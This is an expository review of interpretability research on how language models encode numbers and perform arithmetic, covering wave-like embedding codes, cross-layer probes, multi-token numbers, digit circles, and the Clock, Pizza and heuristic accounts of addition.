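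The first layer is probably the embedding. If so, the embedding table has a wave-like code for numbers that a probe trained on the table can read. The middle layers also have a wave-like code, but a probe trained on either code can't be used on the other.

A change of scale can't cause the failure. The score formula has no constant term, so doubling the vector doubles every score and leaves the order of the candidates unchanged. A shift might cause it. If the first block adds the same large vector to every number's vector, a probe trained on later layers may depend on that addition and fail on the embeddings, which lack it. Subtracting each layer's average vector before applying the probe would show how much of the failure is due to such a shift.

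### Few features in the middle, many at the ends

Štefánik and colleagues looked for the difference between the codes by examining the trained probes of Llama 3.2 1B. In the middle layers, very few of the weights in $W_{\text{in}}$ were larger than 0.00001, so the probe could read the number from a small set of features. At the two ends, the number was spread over most of the features. (One caption in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the main text and the appendix agree with each other.)

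One proposed explanation is that training rewards the model for giving the right token a much higher score than the others. Spreading a number over many features makes it easier to separate from other tokens. This pressure doesn't act directly on the middle layers, where a few informative features might work better.

This explanation makes sense for the last layer, whose vectors produce the scores. It applies to the input embedding only because Llama 3.2 1B ties its input and output tables. In an untied model, it would give no reason for the input table to spread its numbers out. Comparing tied and untied models of similar size would be a good test of the explanation.

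The count of large weights also reflects the length of a layer's vectors, not only how they encode a number. If the vectors are short, the probe needs larger weights to produce the same scores, so more weights will exceed any fixed threshold. OLMo 2 7B and Phi 4 didn't fit the pattern, since they used many features in the middle layers too. Probes trained on several layers of these two models were more accurate on the first and last layers than such probes were for other models, but still clearly less accurate there than in the middle.

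### Carried along, re-encoded once or rebuilt

A number could be readable in every layer of a model in three ways. The residual stream could carry the embedding, which encodes the number, through all the layers. The first block could convert the embedding into a new code, which the stream then carries instead. Or each block could write the number into the stream again in the same code.

In the Llama models, the embedding's probe and the later layers' probes aren't interchangeable, so the model doesn't simply carry the embedding along. But the first block needn't delete the embedding either. Suppose the embedding has its waves in the first two coordinates of the vector, and the first block writes new, stronger waves into the next two. A probe trained on the new waves would fail on the embedding, where those coordinates are empty. A probe trained on the embedding would keep working until later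 blocks wrote something else into the first two coordinates. The strong separation that Štefánik and colleagues describe suggests that later blocks do this. It would also agree with what Mickus and colleagues found for ordinary tokens in BERT, where the input made up only a small share of the final vector.

The cross-layer test can't show whether the first block writes the code once or every block writes it again, because the middle layers would share a code either way. Telling these apart requires looking at what each block adds. Štefánik and colleagues tried to read the number from each component inside the blocks of Llama 3.2 1B. The final matrix of the attention step mostly destroyed the wave-like code, but the MLP's output largely had it again. They conclude that the layers' outputs still stay consistent mainly because the residual stream carries the code from block to block.

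Attention only adds to the residual stream, so the MLP still receives the intact number and has nothing to repair. When they describe the MLP as reconstructing the code, they make the process sound more fragile than it is. The MLP's readable output is better understood as an extra copy, which could reinforce the code or simply be a by-product of the MLP's other work.

Three interventions bear on whether the model needs these copies, and none of them settles it:

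- When Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of one MLP at a time, only the first MLP stood out at the numbers' own positions. If every block had to write the number again, replacing a later MLP's output there should have mattered as well. But if many blocks write copies, the model could lose any single one without harm.
- Štefánik and colleagues removed entire layers from Llama 3.2 3B, choosing layers that seemed to introduce errors into multiplication and division. Arithmetic improved in four of six cases, and one removal raised accuracy in multiplication from 90.38% to 92.91%. The model evidently didn't need those particular layers to preserve the number.
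- When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the helix from GPT-J's vectors, the later blocks didn't make up for the loss, although most of the vector was still there. So they don't seem able to rebuild the helix from the rest of the vector. They might still refresh it as long as it is present.

The model doesn't need attention to earlier words to maintain the code either, at least in bare sums. In Llama3-8B, heads in layers 15 and 16 copy the two numbers to the last position. Nikankin and colleagues blocked attention in all earlier layers from moving information into the numbers' positions, and the model's arithmetic didn't get worse. So what those heads copy must come from each number's own token, through the MLPs and the residual stream.

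The evidence therefore best supports the account that the first block re-encodes the number and the residual stream carries the new code, while later MLPs add copies that may or may not be needed. However, this evidence comes from different models. Running the cross-layer test, removing the helix, and replacing several MLPs at once, all in the same model, would distinguish the explanations much better, but nobody has done all three.

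### Probes trained on sums fail on ordinary text

A code for numbers that works in every layer may not work in every kind of text. Štefánik and colleagues trained one set of probes for Llama 3.2 1B on numbers in bare sums and another on numbers in natural-language passages. Each set worked well on new examples of the kind it was trained on. The probes trained on passages also worked on sums, but the probes trained on sums did badly on passages.

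One set of probes could read numbers in both bare sums and sentences, so the model must use at least partly the same code in both. Probes trained only on bare sums probably transfer poorly because bare sums all look alike. Such a probe can rely on any feature that identifies the number, including features that the words of a real sentence would disturb. A probe trained on varied sentences has to find features that stay reliable across them. Brunner and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in BERT, where a decoder trained on the last layer read earlier layers better than decoders trained on earlier layers read the last.

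Even the natural-language collection is less varied than its list of subjects suggests. Judging by dataset size, about 84% of it is mathematical problems and reasoning questions, about 15% is medical codes, and only 1% is recipes and legal dates. Unless the researchers balanced their sample, the probes mostly learned from passages with numbers meant for calculation.

The asymmetry also affects how well the other results generalize. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix to numbers that always followed the same short instruction, so some of its directions may be specific to that kind of prompt. The model-by-model comparison of cross-layer probes, which showed the separation between the embeddings and the hidden layers of the Llama models, also used bare sums. This matters less for the embedding, which is the same in any text. It matters more for the middle layers, where a probe trained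 on sums may rely on features that are absent from ordinary sentences.

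## Numbers split over several tokens

An embedding table has a row for 742 only if the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, keeps "742" in one piece. Otherwise the table contains no vector for 742 that anyone could plot or probe. How many numbers have a row varies widely between models:

| Model | Whole numbers below 1,000 with their own row |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 | all 1,000 |
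| Mamba-2.8B | 877 |
| GPT-2 | 819 |
| GPT-J | every number from 0 to 361, with gaps after that |
| Qwen 2, Gemma 2, Mistral | only 0 to 9 |

Fu and colleagues counted the rows for the first three lines. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) lists the models in the last line as splitting numbers digit by digit.

A model family's name doesn't reliably indicate how its models split numbers. Early Llama models split every number into digits, as *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes, but Llama 3 doesn't. The token counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) show Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi all splitting 99 into two digits, but the Phi 4 models that Kadlčík and colleagues probed have a token for every number up to 999. It's safer to run the exact model's tokenizer on a few numbers.

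If a model splits numbers into single digits, its embedding table has ten rows for digits and none for larger numbers. A Fourier spectrum of ten rows can show only five periods (10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2), so a wave that repeats every hundred numbers can't appear in it. A peak at period 10 is weak evidence of a repeating pattern, because one cycle covers the whole table and a steady change from 0 to 9 would produce the same peak. The model uses the same row for "7" in 742, 17 and 1970, so that row can't encode the digit's place.

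The layers therefore have to build any vector for 742. Each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "7" is the same whether the number is 7, 74 or 742. The vector at "2" is the first that can represent the whole number. There, attention has to bring in the 7 and the 4 and preserve their order. If it added both through the same matrix with equal weight, 742 and 472 would have the same vector. For example, one attention head could copy the previous token into some directions of the vector, and another could copy the token before that into other directions.

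A model might also not need a vector for the whole number. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that a model with single-digit tokens can write 578 one digit at a time and do the rest of the calculation in later steps, whereas Llama 3 has to produce "578" in one step. So we need evidence that such vectors exist.

Giving every number its own row in the embedding table wouldn't solve the problem either. When Fu and colleagues gave most of the numbers in six-digit addition their own rows, the model's table had neither the usual spikes nor readable remainders. The tables from their single-token sums below 1,000 were similar.

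### 48,305 under two tokenizers

48305 becomes five tokens in a model that splits every digit. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one to three digits, and GPT-style tokenizers group digits in threes from the left, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations*. This grouping splits 48305 into two tokens, 483 and 05.

| | Single digits | Groups of three from the left |
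|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4, 8, 3, 0, 5 | 483, 05 |
| Embedding at the last position | "5" | "05" |
| What that embedding can identify | the last digit | the last two digits |
| What attention must bring in | 4, 8, 3 and 0 | 483 |
| How the value is composed | 4 × 10,000 + 8 × 1,000 + 3 × 100 + 0 × 10 + 5 | 483 × 100 + 5 |

The waves in the row for 483, however clear, encode only 483 and not the longer number it begins. The wave with period 10 encodes the last digit, 3. That 3 is the hundreds digit in 48305, which splits into 483 and 05, but the thousands digit in 483052, which splits into 483 and 052. The scale of the first group depends on how many digits follow, and the model gets that information only at the second group.

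Grouping the digits of 48305 from the right would give 48 and 305, and the last group of any number would always count ones. Writing the number as 48,305 should have the same effect, since the comma separates the 48 from the 305. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* cites experiments by Singh and Strouse (2024) in which reversing the grouping direction improved arithmetic. A plausible reason is that grouping from the left misaligns the numbers. In 48305 + 1200, it pairs 483, which counts hundreds, with 120, which counts tens.

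### Reading the earlier pieces at the last token

In *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, another version of their study of universal number codes, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested whether the vector at a number's last token contains information about the earlier tokens. They took BBC news articles published after the models' training data ended, replaced the numbers with ones two to six tokens long, and ran the text through Llama 3.2 1B. They then trained sinusoidal probes on the last token's vector to identify each earlier token from 1,000 candidates.

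The probe was 99% accurate for the second-to-last token. In 48305, it would read 483 from the vector at "05", whose own embedding contains no information about 483. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens, which are at least a billion, and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

Feucht and colleagues found that, in the early layers, the representation of the last token of a word or name often loses information about the earlier tokens. Numbers seem to behave differently, but Feucht and colleagues trained their probes on random text, while Štefánik and colleagues trained theirs specifically on the last tokens of numbers, which makes those probes more likely to succeed.

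The same study repeated the test with the tuned lens, which converts an intermediate vector into the form the output table takes as input. The lens was far worse than the sinusoidal probes at recovering the pieces of numbers. Someone using only the lens might have concluded that the last token's vector contains much less information about the earlier pieces than it does.

The lens is poorly suited to this task because it is trained to match the model's final prediction of the next token. The piece "483" may affect that prediction only slightly once the model has reached "05", so the training does little to make the lens preserve it. The probe was trained to recover this piece and also had a form suited to numbers. The comparison doesn't show which advantage mattered more, but training an ordinary classifier on the same pieces would help separate their effects.

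This also weakens one of Štefánik and colleagues' conclusions. They suggest that models preserve earlier pieces more accurately for numbers than for ordinary text, but they applied the lens to 1,000 ordinary tokens and had no specialised probe for them. The lens also did badly on numbers, so part of the difference may come from the tool.

The near-zero result for the fifth piece needs the same caution, since a different probe might still find it. Even if the piece is missing from the last token's vector, attention in a later layer can still retrieve it from the vector at the piece's own position.

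### A circle for each digit

Recovering the pieces is not the same as recovering the number, because 483 and 05 are only a list until the model has given each of them a scale. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, came closer to testing this. They ran the numbers up to 2,000 through Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and took the vector at each number's last token. For each place (units, tens and so on), they fitted a linear map from the vector to a point on a circle,

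$$\text{circle}_b(t) = \left[\cos\tfrac{2\pi t}{b},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi t}{b}\right],$$

where $t$ is the digit and $b$ the base. In base 10, the ten digits are 36 degrees apart, like the numbers on a ten-hour clock. The probes trained on 1,800 numbers, and a prediction for one of the other 200 counted as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives the average accuracy from layer 3 onward.

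| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 13% |
| 5 | 67% | 72% |
| 9 | 7% | 8% |
| 10 | 91% | 92% |
| 11 | 8% | 12% |
| 2,000 (one circle for the whole value) | 0% | 0% |

The fairest comparison is between base 10 and bases 9 and 11, since numbers in this range have up to four digits in all three. Base 2 needs up to eleven digits, and one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. Base 5 probably does well because 5 divides 10, so the last decimal digit determines the last base-5 digit.

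Mistral's accuracy in base 10 was 100% in its best layer. Mistral makes each digit a separate token, so the embedding at the end of 1742 is just that of "2", and the layers must have added the 1, 7 and 4. This took several layers, as accuracy was especially low in the first three, whereas the first block is enough to re-encode a single-token number.

Llama 3 provides better evidence than Mistral that a model arranges digits by place value. In Mistral, the hundreds digit is always two tokens before the last, so the probe would succeed even if the model only kept a list of recent digits. If Llama 3 groups digits from the left, 1742 becomes 174 and 2, so the 7 is the middle digit of the first token, whereas in 742 it is the first digit of the only token. The same hundreds-digit probe has to work in both cases. About half the test numbers have four digits, so the probe couldn't average 91% unless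 it usually succeeded in both.

The probes, trained only on digits, also worked to some extent on numbers written as words. For "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B, accuracy peaked at 68.6% in layer 14. The layers evidently give "twenty-two" and "22" similar representations, even though the two share no tokens.

Levy and Geva conclude that models represent a number's digits rather than its value. The single large circle's failure only weakly supports this, because neighbouring numbers on it are just 0.18 degrees apart and a little noise can make one look like another. A probe that combines several waves can recover the exact value, as Kadlčík and colleagues showed for the embedding table.

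The digit probes also can't easily distinguish separate digits from the smooth waves of the previous sections. The circle for the units digit is a wave with period 10, and a probe could read the tens digit from a smooth wave with period 100 alone. That wave puts 30 at 3.0 tenths of a turn, 37 at 3.7 and 39 at 3.9. If the probe rotates everything back by 0.45 tenths, these become 2.55, 3.25 and 3.45, which all round to 3. The same rotation works for every other tens digit, although it leaves little room for noise in numbers ending in 0 or 9.

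Llama 3 8B's mistakes give some independent support for a code based on digits. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100, and when it added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit. A model that relied on approximate size should also compare 121 and 821 more accurately than 121 and 122, but among pairs that differ in only one digit, accuracy was 92% when that digit was the hundreds and 94% when it was the units. All of these numbers were below 1,000 and so were single tokens, which means that a model can develop digit-like behaviour without having numbers split into digits.

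To test whether the model uses these digit circles to produce its answers, Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the number's vector at layer 3 along the two directions of one digit's circle. This moves the digit to the opposite side of the circle, which shifts it by five, so reversing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 15% of the time for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. Around half of the answers were close, such as those with the changed digit off by one. Replacing the number with a random one would succeed 0.1% of the time, and a similar intervention along a straight line succeeded less than 1% of the time.

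The circles affect the answer, but the intervention was strong. The researchers multiplied the reversed part by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They used only the numbers from 0 to 999, so the experiment provides no causal evidence about numbers that Llama 3 splits over several tokens.

### Remainders of numbers up to 999,999

Fu and colleagues tested much larger numbers. They trained linear probes on the last token's vector from a middle layer to predict the number's remainder when divided by $T$. The scores are again Cohen's kappa as a percentage, where 0 is guessing. The last row gives the calculated score a probe could get on Llama 3 from the last token alone, if the tokenizer groups digits from the left and the test numbers are spread evenly over the whole range.

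| Model | $T$ = 10 | $T$ = 100 | $T$ = 1,000 | $T$ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.1 | −1.2 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98.1 | 96.3 | 88.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.1 | 98.5 | 92.1 | −0.5 |
| Last token alone | 100 | 99.2 | 91.0 | about 0 |

The last token usually determines these remainders, although Fu and colleagues describe this as a harder test than probing single tokens because the last token doesn't determine the whole number. The last token always contains the last digit, and for the roughly 90% of numbers up to 999,999 that have six digits, it contains all three digits needed for $T$ = 1,000. The Llama scores are about what a probe would get if it ignored the earlier token. If the researchers sampled each length equally often, the last token would determine far fewer of the remainders, and similar scores would be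 evidence that the model combines the tokens.

The results for GPT-2 are more suggestive. GPT-2 has no single token for 181 of the numbers below 1,000, so it probably splits many numbers less regularly, with fewer than three digits in the last token. Fu and colleagues also say the result extends to $T$ = 10,000, which always requires a digit from an earlier token, but their table stops at 1,000.

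A number's remainder on division by 7 depends on every digit, so if a probe could read it, that would be strong evidence that the model combines the tokens into one number. But the failure at $T$ = 7 isn't strong evidence that the model doesn't combine them, because probes can't read that remainder from these models' single-token embeddings either. DeepSeek-V3 would be a better choice for this test because it is the only model probed whose single-token embeddings do let probes read the remainder.

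## How operands become an answer

In the prompt "15+93=", the model predicts the answer at the equals sign, where the embedding contains nothing about 15 or 93. Attention has to bring in the codes for both numbers, and some part of the model then has to combine them into 108, which appears nowhere in the prompt. Without both steps, a code for 15 could survive perfectly at its own position and still not help the model predict the answer.

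Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds two numbers using the Clock algorithm, which represents the numbers as angles and adds those angles. Nanda and colleagues had earlier described this algorithm in a one-layer transformer.

### Adding 15 and 93 as angles

On a wave with period 10, each step of one is a turn of 36 degrees. The number 15 is therefore at 540 degrees, which is the same as 180 after we take away a full turn, and 93 is at 108 degrees. The angles add up to 288, or 8 × 36, so the answer ends in 8. The other periods in the helix work the same way:

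| Period | Angle of 15 | Angle of 93 | Sum of angles | Remainder of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 0° | 216° | 216° | 3 |
| 10 | 180° | 108° | 288° | 8 |
| 100 | 54° | 334.8° | 28.8° | 8 |

The model doesn't have to carry digits from one column to the next, because full turns drop out. But all four periods divide 100, so the waves fit 8 and 108 equally well. Only the helix's linear component can distinguish the two numbers, and it can do so even when it is off by almost 50.

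The model's vectors contain cosines and sines rather than angles, which makes the addition harder than it looks. On the wave with period 10, 15 is at the point (−1, 0) and 93 is at (−0.31, 0.95). If the model just adds these points, it gets (−1.31, 0.95), which is at 144 degrees, half of the angle it needs. To add the angles themselves, it has to multiply:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

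These formulas give (0.31, −0.95), the point for 8. A model that runs the Clock must therefore multiply a coordinate of one operand by a coordinate of the other somewhere in its computation.

### The Clock account of GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it got 80.5% right. They patched individual attention heads, MLPs and neurons at the last position to find which ones mattered. In their account, the model encodes the two operands and then computes the answer in three stages.

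First, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position. GPT-J has 448 heads, but patching 20 of them achieved 83.9% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20 copy the helices, which later MLPs then use.

Next, MLPs 14 to 18 turn the two helices into a helix for $a+b$, with some help from four heads in layers 15 to 18. A helix for the sum fits the outputs of these MLPs better with each layer. Most of the MLPs' effect on the answer is indirect, passing through later parts of the model.

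Finally, MLPs 19 to 27 use the helix for $a+b$ to raise the score of the correct token. Five late heads, mostly in layers 24 to 26, also pass this helix to the output.

The evidence for the second stage's result is good. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the whole vector at the last position with a fitted helix for $a+b$, and at some layers this nine-parameter helix did better than 27 principal components. They also found that the inputs to the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of all neurons, rise and fall regularly with $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing these inputs with a fitted formula of waves and straight lines preserved roughly 75% of the original performance.

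The evidence is weakest for the multiplication step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric formulas above, but they couldn't isolate that calculation in the model. They show that the MLPs take in codes for $a$ and $b$ and produce a code for $a+b$, but another procedure with the same inputs and outputs would pass most of the same tests. The account also fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than GPT-J. The helix for $a+b$ had less effect on Llama's answer, so Llama may use other methods as well.

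A small experiment by Kantamneni and Tegmark suggests why a model adds in circles even though its vectors also contain a straight line. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors after the first block, and the fit was very close ($R^2$ = 0.997). They then added numbers by adding their positions on this line. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. As with the probes for exact values, the short waves can separate neighbouring numbers that the line confuses.

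When GPT-J gave a wrong number, the answer was exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 27.9%. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than ten, so a failure to carry the one probably doesn't explain them. This fits the Clock, which has no carrying step. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the fault lies in the last stage, where the model converts the helix into scores.

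### Removing the fast or the slow waves

Zhou and colleagues tested the role of the waves by removing some of them. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260, which it then did with 99.74% accuracy. From every attention and MLP output, they removed only the part that would add waves of chosen frequencies to the scores of the numbers 0 to 520. They separated slow waves from fast ones at 50 cycles over the 520 numbers, so the slow waves have periods longer than about 10, and the fast ones include the familiar periods of 10, 5, 2.5 and 2.

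| Waves removed | From attention and MLPs | From attention only | From MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5.94% | 99.12% | 35.89% |
| Fast | 27.08% | 78.36% | 98.10% |

As expected, removing the slow waves from the model's MLPs typically left its answers off by 10, 50 or 100 but with the right last digit, while removing the fast waves from attention left them off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues also tried keeping only one wave. With just the wave of period 2, the model's answer was correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time. With just the wave of period 520, its answers were nearly always wrong but clustered around the right one.

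They conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly works out remainders such as the last digit. The table supports the first claim better than the second. Removing the fast waves from the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, but removing them from the MLPs when they are already gone from attention lowers it by another 51. The MLPs evidently contribute to the last digit too, and attention can compensate when only their contribution is missing.

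The conclusion also seems to conflict with the Clock account, in which MLPs do the adding and attention mostly moves information. Part of the conflict may be real, since the models differ and only one was fine-tuned on sums. But filtering only shows which components output a wave, and other components may have computed it. GPT-J's five late heads pass on a helix that earlier MLPs made, so filtering those heads would damage the answer even though they do no arithmetic.

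GPT-2 uses the same table for embedding and output, so if attention copies an operand's original embedding code to the last position, the filter removes the waves in that copy too. This would also make attention's contribution to the arithmetic look larger than it is.

### Calculations that need more than the helix

The helix is a good substitute for GPT-J's number vectors in addition and subtraction. But in an earlier comparison, nine principal components worked better than the helix for dividing by 5 and rounding down, for multiplying by 1.5, and for solving $x - a = 0$.

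The helix may be missing information needed for the division and the multiplication. When two numbers are added, their last digits determine the last digit of the answer. This isn't true of multiplication by 1.5, because 4 becomes 6 but 14 becomes 21. Multiplication was tested only on even values of $a$, for which the last digit of the answer depends on the remainder when $a$ is divided by 20. For division by 5, rounded down, the last digit depends on the remainder when $a$ is divided by 50. The fitted helix has no waves with periods of 20 or 50, so the model would have to get this information from the coarser wave with period 100, or from somewhere else.

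This can't explain the third task, which only requires the model to repeat $a$. There, the principal components may capture information about the token itself rather than its value, but no experiment has tested this.

### Addition as a bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues describe arithmetic in GPT-J and three other models very differently. In their view, these models add numbers using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. The bag is a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers a little more likely.

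One neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of one operand, such as being even, and often produce a feature for later layers to use. For 15 + 93, suppose one rule raises the scores of even answers, another those of answers that end in 3 or 8, and a third those of answers between 100 and 115. Only 108 satisfies all three, although none of the rules adds the two numbers.

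To find out how common such rules are, the researchers took the 200 most important neurons in each of Llama3-8B's last 16 layers, separately for each of the four operations. They counted a neuron as matching a rule if the prompts that activated it most strongly had more than 60% overlap with the prompts that fit the rule. By this test, 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule.

They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, more than it fell on other problems. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

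The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail where too few rules applied. On the problems it got wrong, those neurons together added slightly less to the right answer's score. Some neurons also failed to respond to problems that their rule should have covered, so the model's approach looks more like a patchwork of rules than a general method.

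This seems to contradict the Clock account, and both groups studied GPT-J. But a neuron that responds to even sums could be a heuristic or the part of a Clock that handles period 2, and we can't tell which by looking at that neuron alone. The accounts differ on how the neurons work as a group. In a Clock, neurons with the same period should work together to produce the right angle for every pair of operands, whereas in a bag of heuristics they only need to be helpful often enough.

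The existing evidence gives some support to both views. Smooth waves reproduced about 75% of the performance of GPT-J's important neurons, which would be surprising if the rules were unrelated to waves. The remaining quarter could come from rules about ranges and other things that waves describe badly. Nikankin and colleagues deny only that waves are the whole mechanism. They acknowledge that they chose the categories of rules by looking for patterns that people would recognise, so the 91% partly reflects that choice.

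### The Clock and the Pizza

The disagreement about GPT-J is hard to settle because the model is large. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks small enough to analyse much more completely. They trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder on division by 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which combines the two numbers' vectors in the same way whatever the numbers are.

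Both networks learned embedding tables in which the numbers form circles, but they add in different ways. The network with ordinary attention uses the Clock, and the one with constant attention uses a method that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm starts with the calculation that went wrong in the example above, where adding the points for 15 and 93 gave an angle of 144 degrees instead of 288. On a circle of ten digits, the midpoint between 5 and 3 is at that same angle. The sum of 9 and 9 also ends in 8, and their midpoint is directly opposite, at 324 degrees. Every pair of digits whose sum ends in 8 has its midpoint on this line through the centre, and each of the other possible last digits has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer from the pair of opposite "pizza slices" that contains the midpoint, unless the midpoint is the centre itself. This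 requires absolute values, which an MLP can produce easily, but it doesn't require multiplying the operands together.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The digits 2 and 7 have their midpoint at the exact centre, and so do 3 and 8, but the first pair's sum ends in 9 and the second's in 1. This weakness shows up in the formulas for the two algorithms. If $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers, the scores for a candidate answer $c$ are

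$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza is 1 when the operands are equal and 0 when they are opposite each other, so the right answer's score depends on how far apart the operands are. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale where values near 0 mean the distance matters a great deal and values near 1 mean it hardly matters. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the other scored 0.85. They also reduced the constant-attention network's table to one circle at a time. For each of its three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

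A network can make up for the Pizza's weakness by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, since numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. The Pizza network's table had three main circles and three more that seemed ideally suited to making up for the weakness of the first three, but the network hardly used the extra ones. It was 99.7% accurate with only the main circles and 16.7% accurate with only the extra ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the extra circles formed early in training and later lost their role but remained visible in the table.

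The Clock and the Pizza can be described as the same algorithm or as different ones, depending on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of a more abstract algorithm related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem generalizes the earlier observation that a number's remainders on division by 2 and by 5 together determine its last digit. Because 59 is prime, remainders on division by 59 can't be broken into smaller ones exactly, so the networks use approximate ones. For instance, the responses of one group of neurons in the Pizza network repeat about every 3.93 numbers, so a neuron that responds strongly to $a$ also responds strongly to $a + 4$ and $a - 4$. Each group narrows down the answer, and together the groups pick out one number. The same description fits the Clock network, but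 the two networks still combine the operands differently and do worse on different sums.

### What the embedding table leaves open

The small networks show that a circle in the embedding table doesn't identify the algorithm. Both algorithms can start from the same embedding vectors for $a$ and $b$, but they differ in what the later weights do with those vectors. Even a correct list of the patterns in a table may also include some that the network barely uses, such as the extra circles.

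The table does give some information about the algorithm here. Its extra circles have a fixed relation to the main ones, so someone who already knew about the Pizza algorithm might recognise it from them. But researchers learned what the circles meant by analysing the rest of the network. The network's design seems to be a better clue than the circles, since Zhong and colleagues found that changing the strength of attention or the width of the network could switch it from one algorithm to the other.

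Earlier results for decimal numbers are consistent with this. GloVe's vectors have the usual spikes, although GloVe has no layers that could perform addition. One of Fu and colleagues' transformers learned to add even though the last digit could not be read from its embeddings.

A specialised network's embedding table can reveal more about which *operation* it has learned. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, trained one-layer transformers to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division by numbers such as 165. The waves in the embeddings appeared only after they grouped the numbers by the largest factor each shares with 165, then reordered each group so that multiplication worked like moving along a cycle. In this order, a few frequencies accounted for over 94% of the pattern's strength in each of the larger groups.

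A smaller example shows why the order matters. For remainders on division by 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, which include every number from 1 to 6. If we count positions from zero, 3 is at position 1, 2 is at position 2, and their product, 6, is at position 3. We can therefore multiply numbers by adding their positions, so waves along this list help with multiplication as waves along 0, 1, 2, 3 help with addition.

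Such conclusions are harder to draw about a general language model, because it uses the same embedding row for 12 in prices, dates, page numbers and sums. Wave patterns across the rows, when the numbers are in counting order, suggest that the model could get remainders from the table with little computation, but they don't show that it adds by rotating angles, or even that it uses those remainders when it adds. The table is most useful as a source of hypotheses for experiments on the layers.

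### One addition module for numbers, months and weekdays

Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 and converting 14 to February, not by moving around the circle of months. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht and colleagues traced this addition to the MLP in layer 18, which the model also uses for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

To find it, they searched the vector at the last position for a few directions that held only one piece of information, such as the starting month. They tested these directions by swapping that part of the vector between two prompts. If the directions hold only the starting month, moving that part from "six months after October" to "two months after April" should produce December, two months after October. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting point or the number of steps worked more than 95% of the time for months,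 weekdays and hours. Just after it, swapping the starting month worked far less often but swapping the answer worked almost every time, so the MLP had evidently combined the two inputs.

At that point, the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle of months at the last position. The circle appeared there only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. The model was also always right when the answer fell within the same year but only 55% accurate when it had to go past December. This suggests that it doesn't move around a circle, where going from November to March would be no harder than going from January to May.

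Patching worked in both directions between ordinary sums and questions about months. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the answer part of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. At layer 18, such swaps gave the predicted result at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, this was about as often as the model is normally right. Patching in the other direction showed that the model had often computed the right sum even when it gave the wrong month. When asked for the month twenty months after October, it could compute 30 but then fail to convert it to a month.

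They also tested the waves directly by training probes to find waves of various periods in ordinary sums, then using the same directions to change the sum in the other tasks. For four months after March, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should turn the answer from July to June. These changes generally shifted the answer as predicted. Because the probes were not trained on months, weekdays or hours, this is strong evidence that the tasks share a code. But the researchers had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal. Goodfire, the company behind the study, acknowledges in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, that this leaves the account incomplete.

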